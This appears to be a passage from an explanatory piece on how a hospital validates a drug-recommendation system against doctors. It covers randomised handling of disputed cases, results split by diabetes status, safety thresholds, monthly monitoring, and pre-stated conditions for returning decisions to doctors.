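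Cases where the system and the experts agree can't show which is better, but they do show whether the system's probabilities are accurate. A pharmacist also runs 600 invented patients with drug allergies through the system. If it never recommends a drug the patient is allergic to, it misses at most 0.5% of allergies like these.

For the next year, the hospital keeps the same version of the system and randomises the disagreements. Two doctors first remove 50 cases in which one of the drugs looks clearly unsafe. A coin toss decides which drug each patient gets in the other 700, which are enough to give a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The hospital has also planned to compare patients with and without diabetes.

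| Disputed cases | Cured with the system's choice | Cured with the doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 205 of 280 (73%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |
| Diabetes | 40 of 70 (57%) | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| All | 245 of 350 (70%) | 210 of 350 (60%) |

The overall result favours the system, but following it for every patient would be a mistake. Among patients without diabetes, the system leads the doctors by 16 points, with a 95% range from 8 to 24. Among those with diabetes, the doctors lead by 14 points. Chance alone could just about explain the doctors' lead, but it would rarely produce such a large difference between the two groups.

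The hospital therefore makes the system's choice the default for patients without diabetes. This should cure about 90 more people a year. Doctors can still overrule the system if they write down a fact that it didn't have. For patients with diabetes, the doctors still decide, and the hospital reviews their reasons to find information the system lacks, such as poor circulation in the foot. If it finds something that seems likely to matter, it can add that to the system's inputs and run the trial again for this group.

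None of the 280 patients without diabetes who received the system's choice had a serious reaction, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.1%. The hospital had decided to review every disputed case until this upper limit fell to 0.5%. That requires 600 cases without a serious reaction, so the hospital needs another 320, which will take about seven months.

After that, doctors choose a drug for only a random 10% of patients without diabetes, and a coin toss still settles disagreements with the system. This produces only about 56 disputed cases a year, too few to detect a gradual decline, so the hospital also compares each month's cures with the number the system predicted. With 333 patients a month and a predicted cure rate of 80%, the actual rate would fall more than five points below the prediction by chance only about once in seven years.

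The hospital writes down in advance what would make it rely on the system less:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| A serious reaction that the system's choice may have caused | Returns to full review by doctors that day, as Utah requires, until it knows the cause |
| Cures fall more than five points below the forecast in a month | Has doctors choose again, with a second doctor breaking ties, and investigates |
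| A new version changes some answers on the saved cases | Treats the changed answers as untested and randomises between the two versions |
| The clinic starts treating children | Runs the system in the background for them, as in the first month |
| Doctors who overrule the system do better in some identifiable group | Gives that group back to the doctors |

A single serious reaction should lead to a review but not necessarily to permanent withdrawal. If one patient in 1,000 reacts badly whoever chooses the drug, the hospital should expect about four reactions a year among its 4,000 patients without diabetes. It should withdraw the system if reactions are more common with the system's choices than with the doctors'. A fall in cures may also have a cause other than the system, such as bacteria becoming resistant to both drugs. The random 10% can help to show this, because cures would also fall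 with the doctors' choices.

A grant-maker with 200 applications a year couldn't follow the same plan. If it disagreed with its system on 15% of them, it would have 30 disputed applications a year and need 23 years to collect 700. Each grant might also take years to show results. The grant-maker could still log every case, ask an independent second reader to break ties, and award small first grants to some of the disputed applicants by lottery. But it would have no good reason to let the system decide alone unless the system's choices turned out to be dramatically better.
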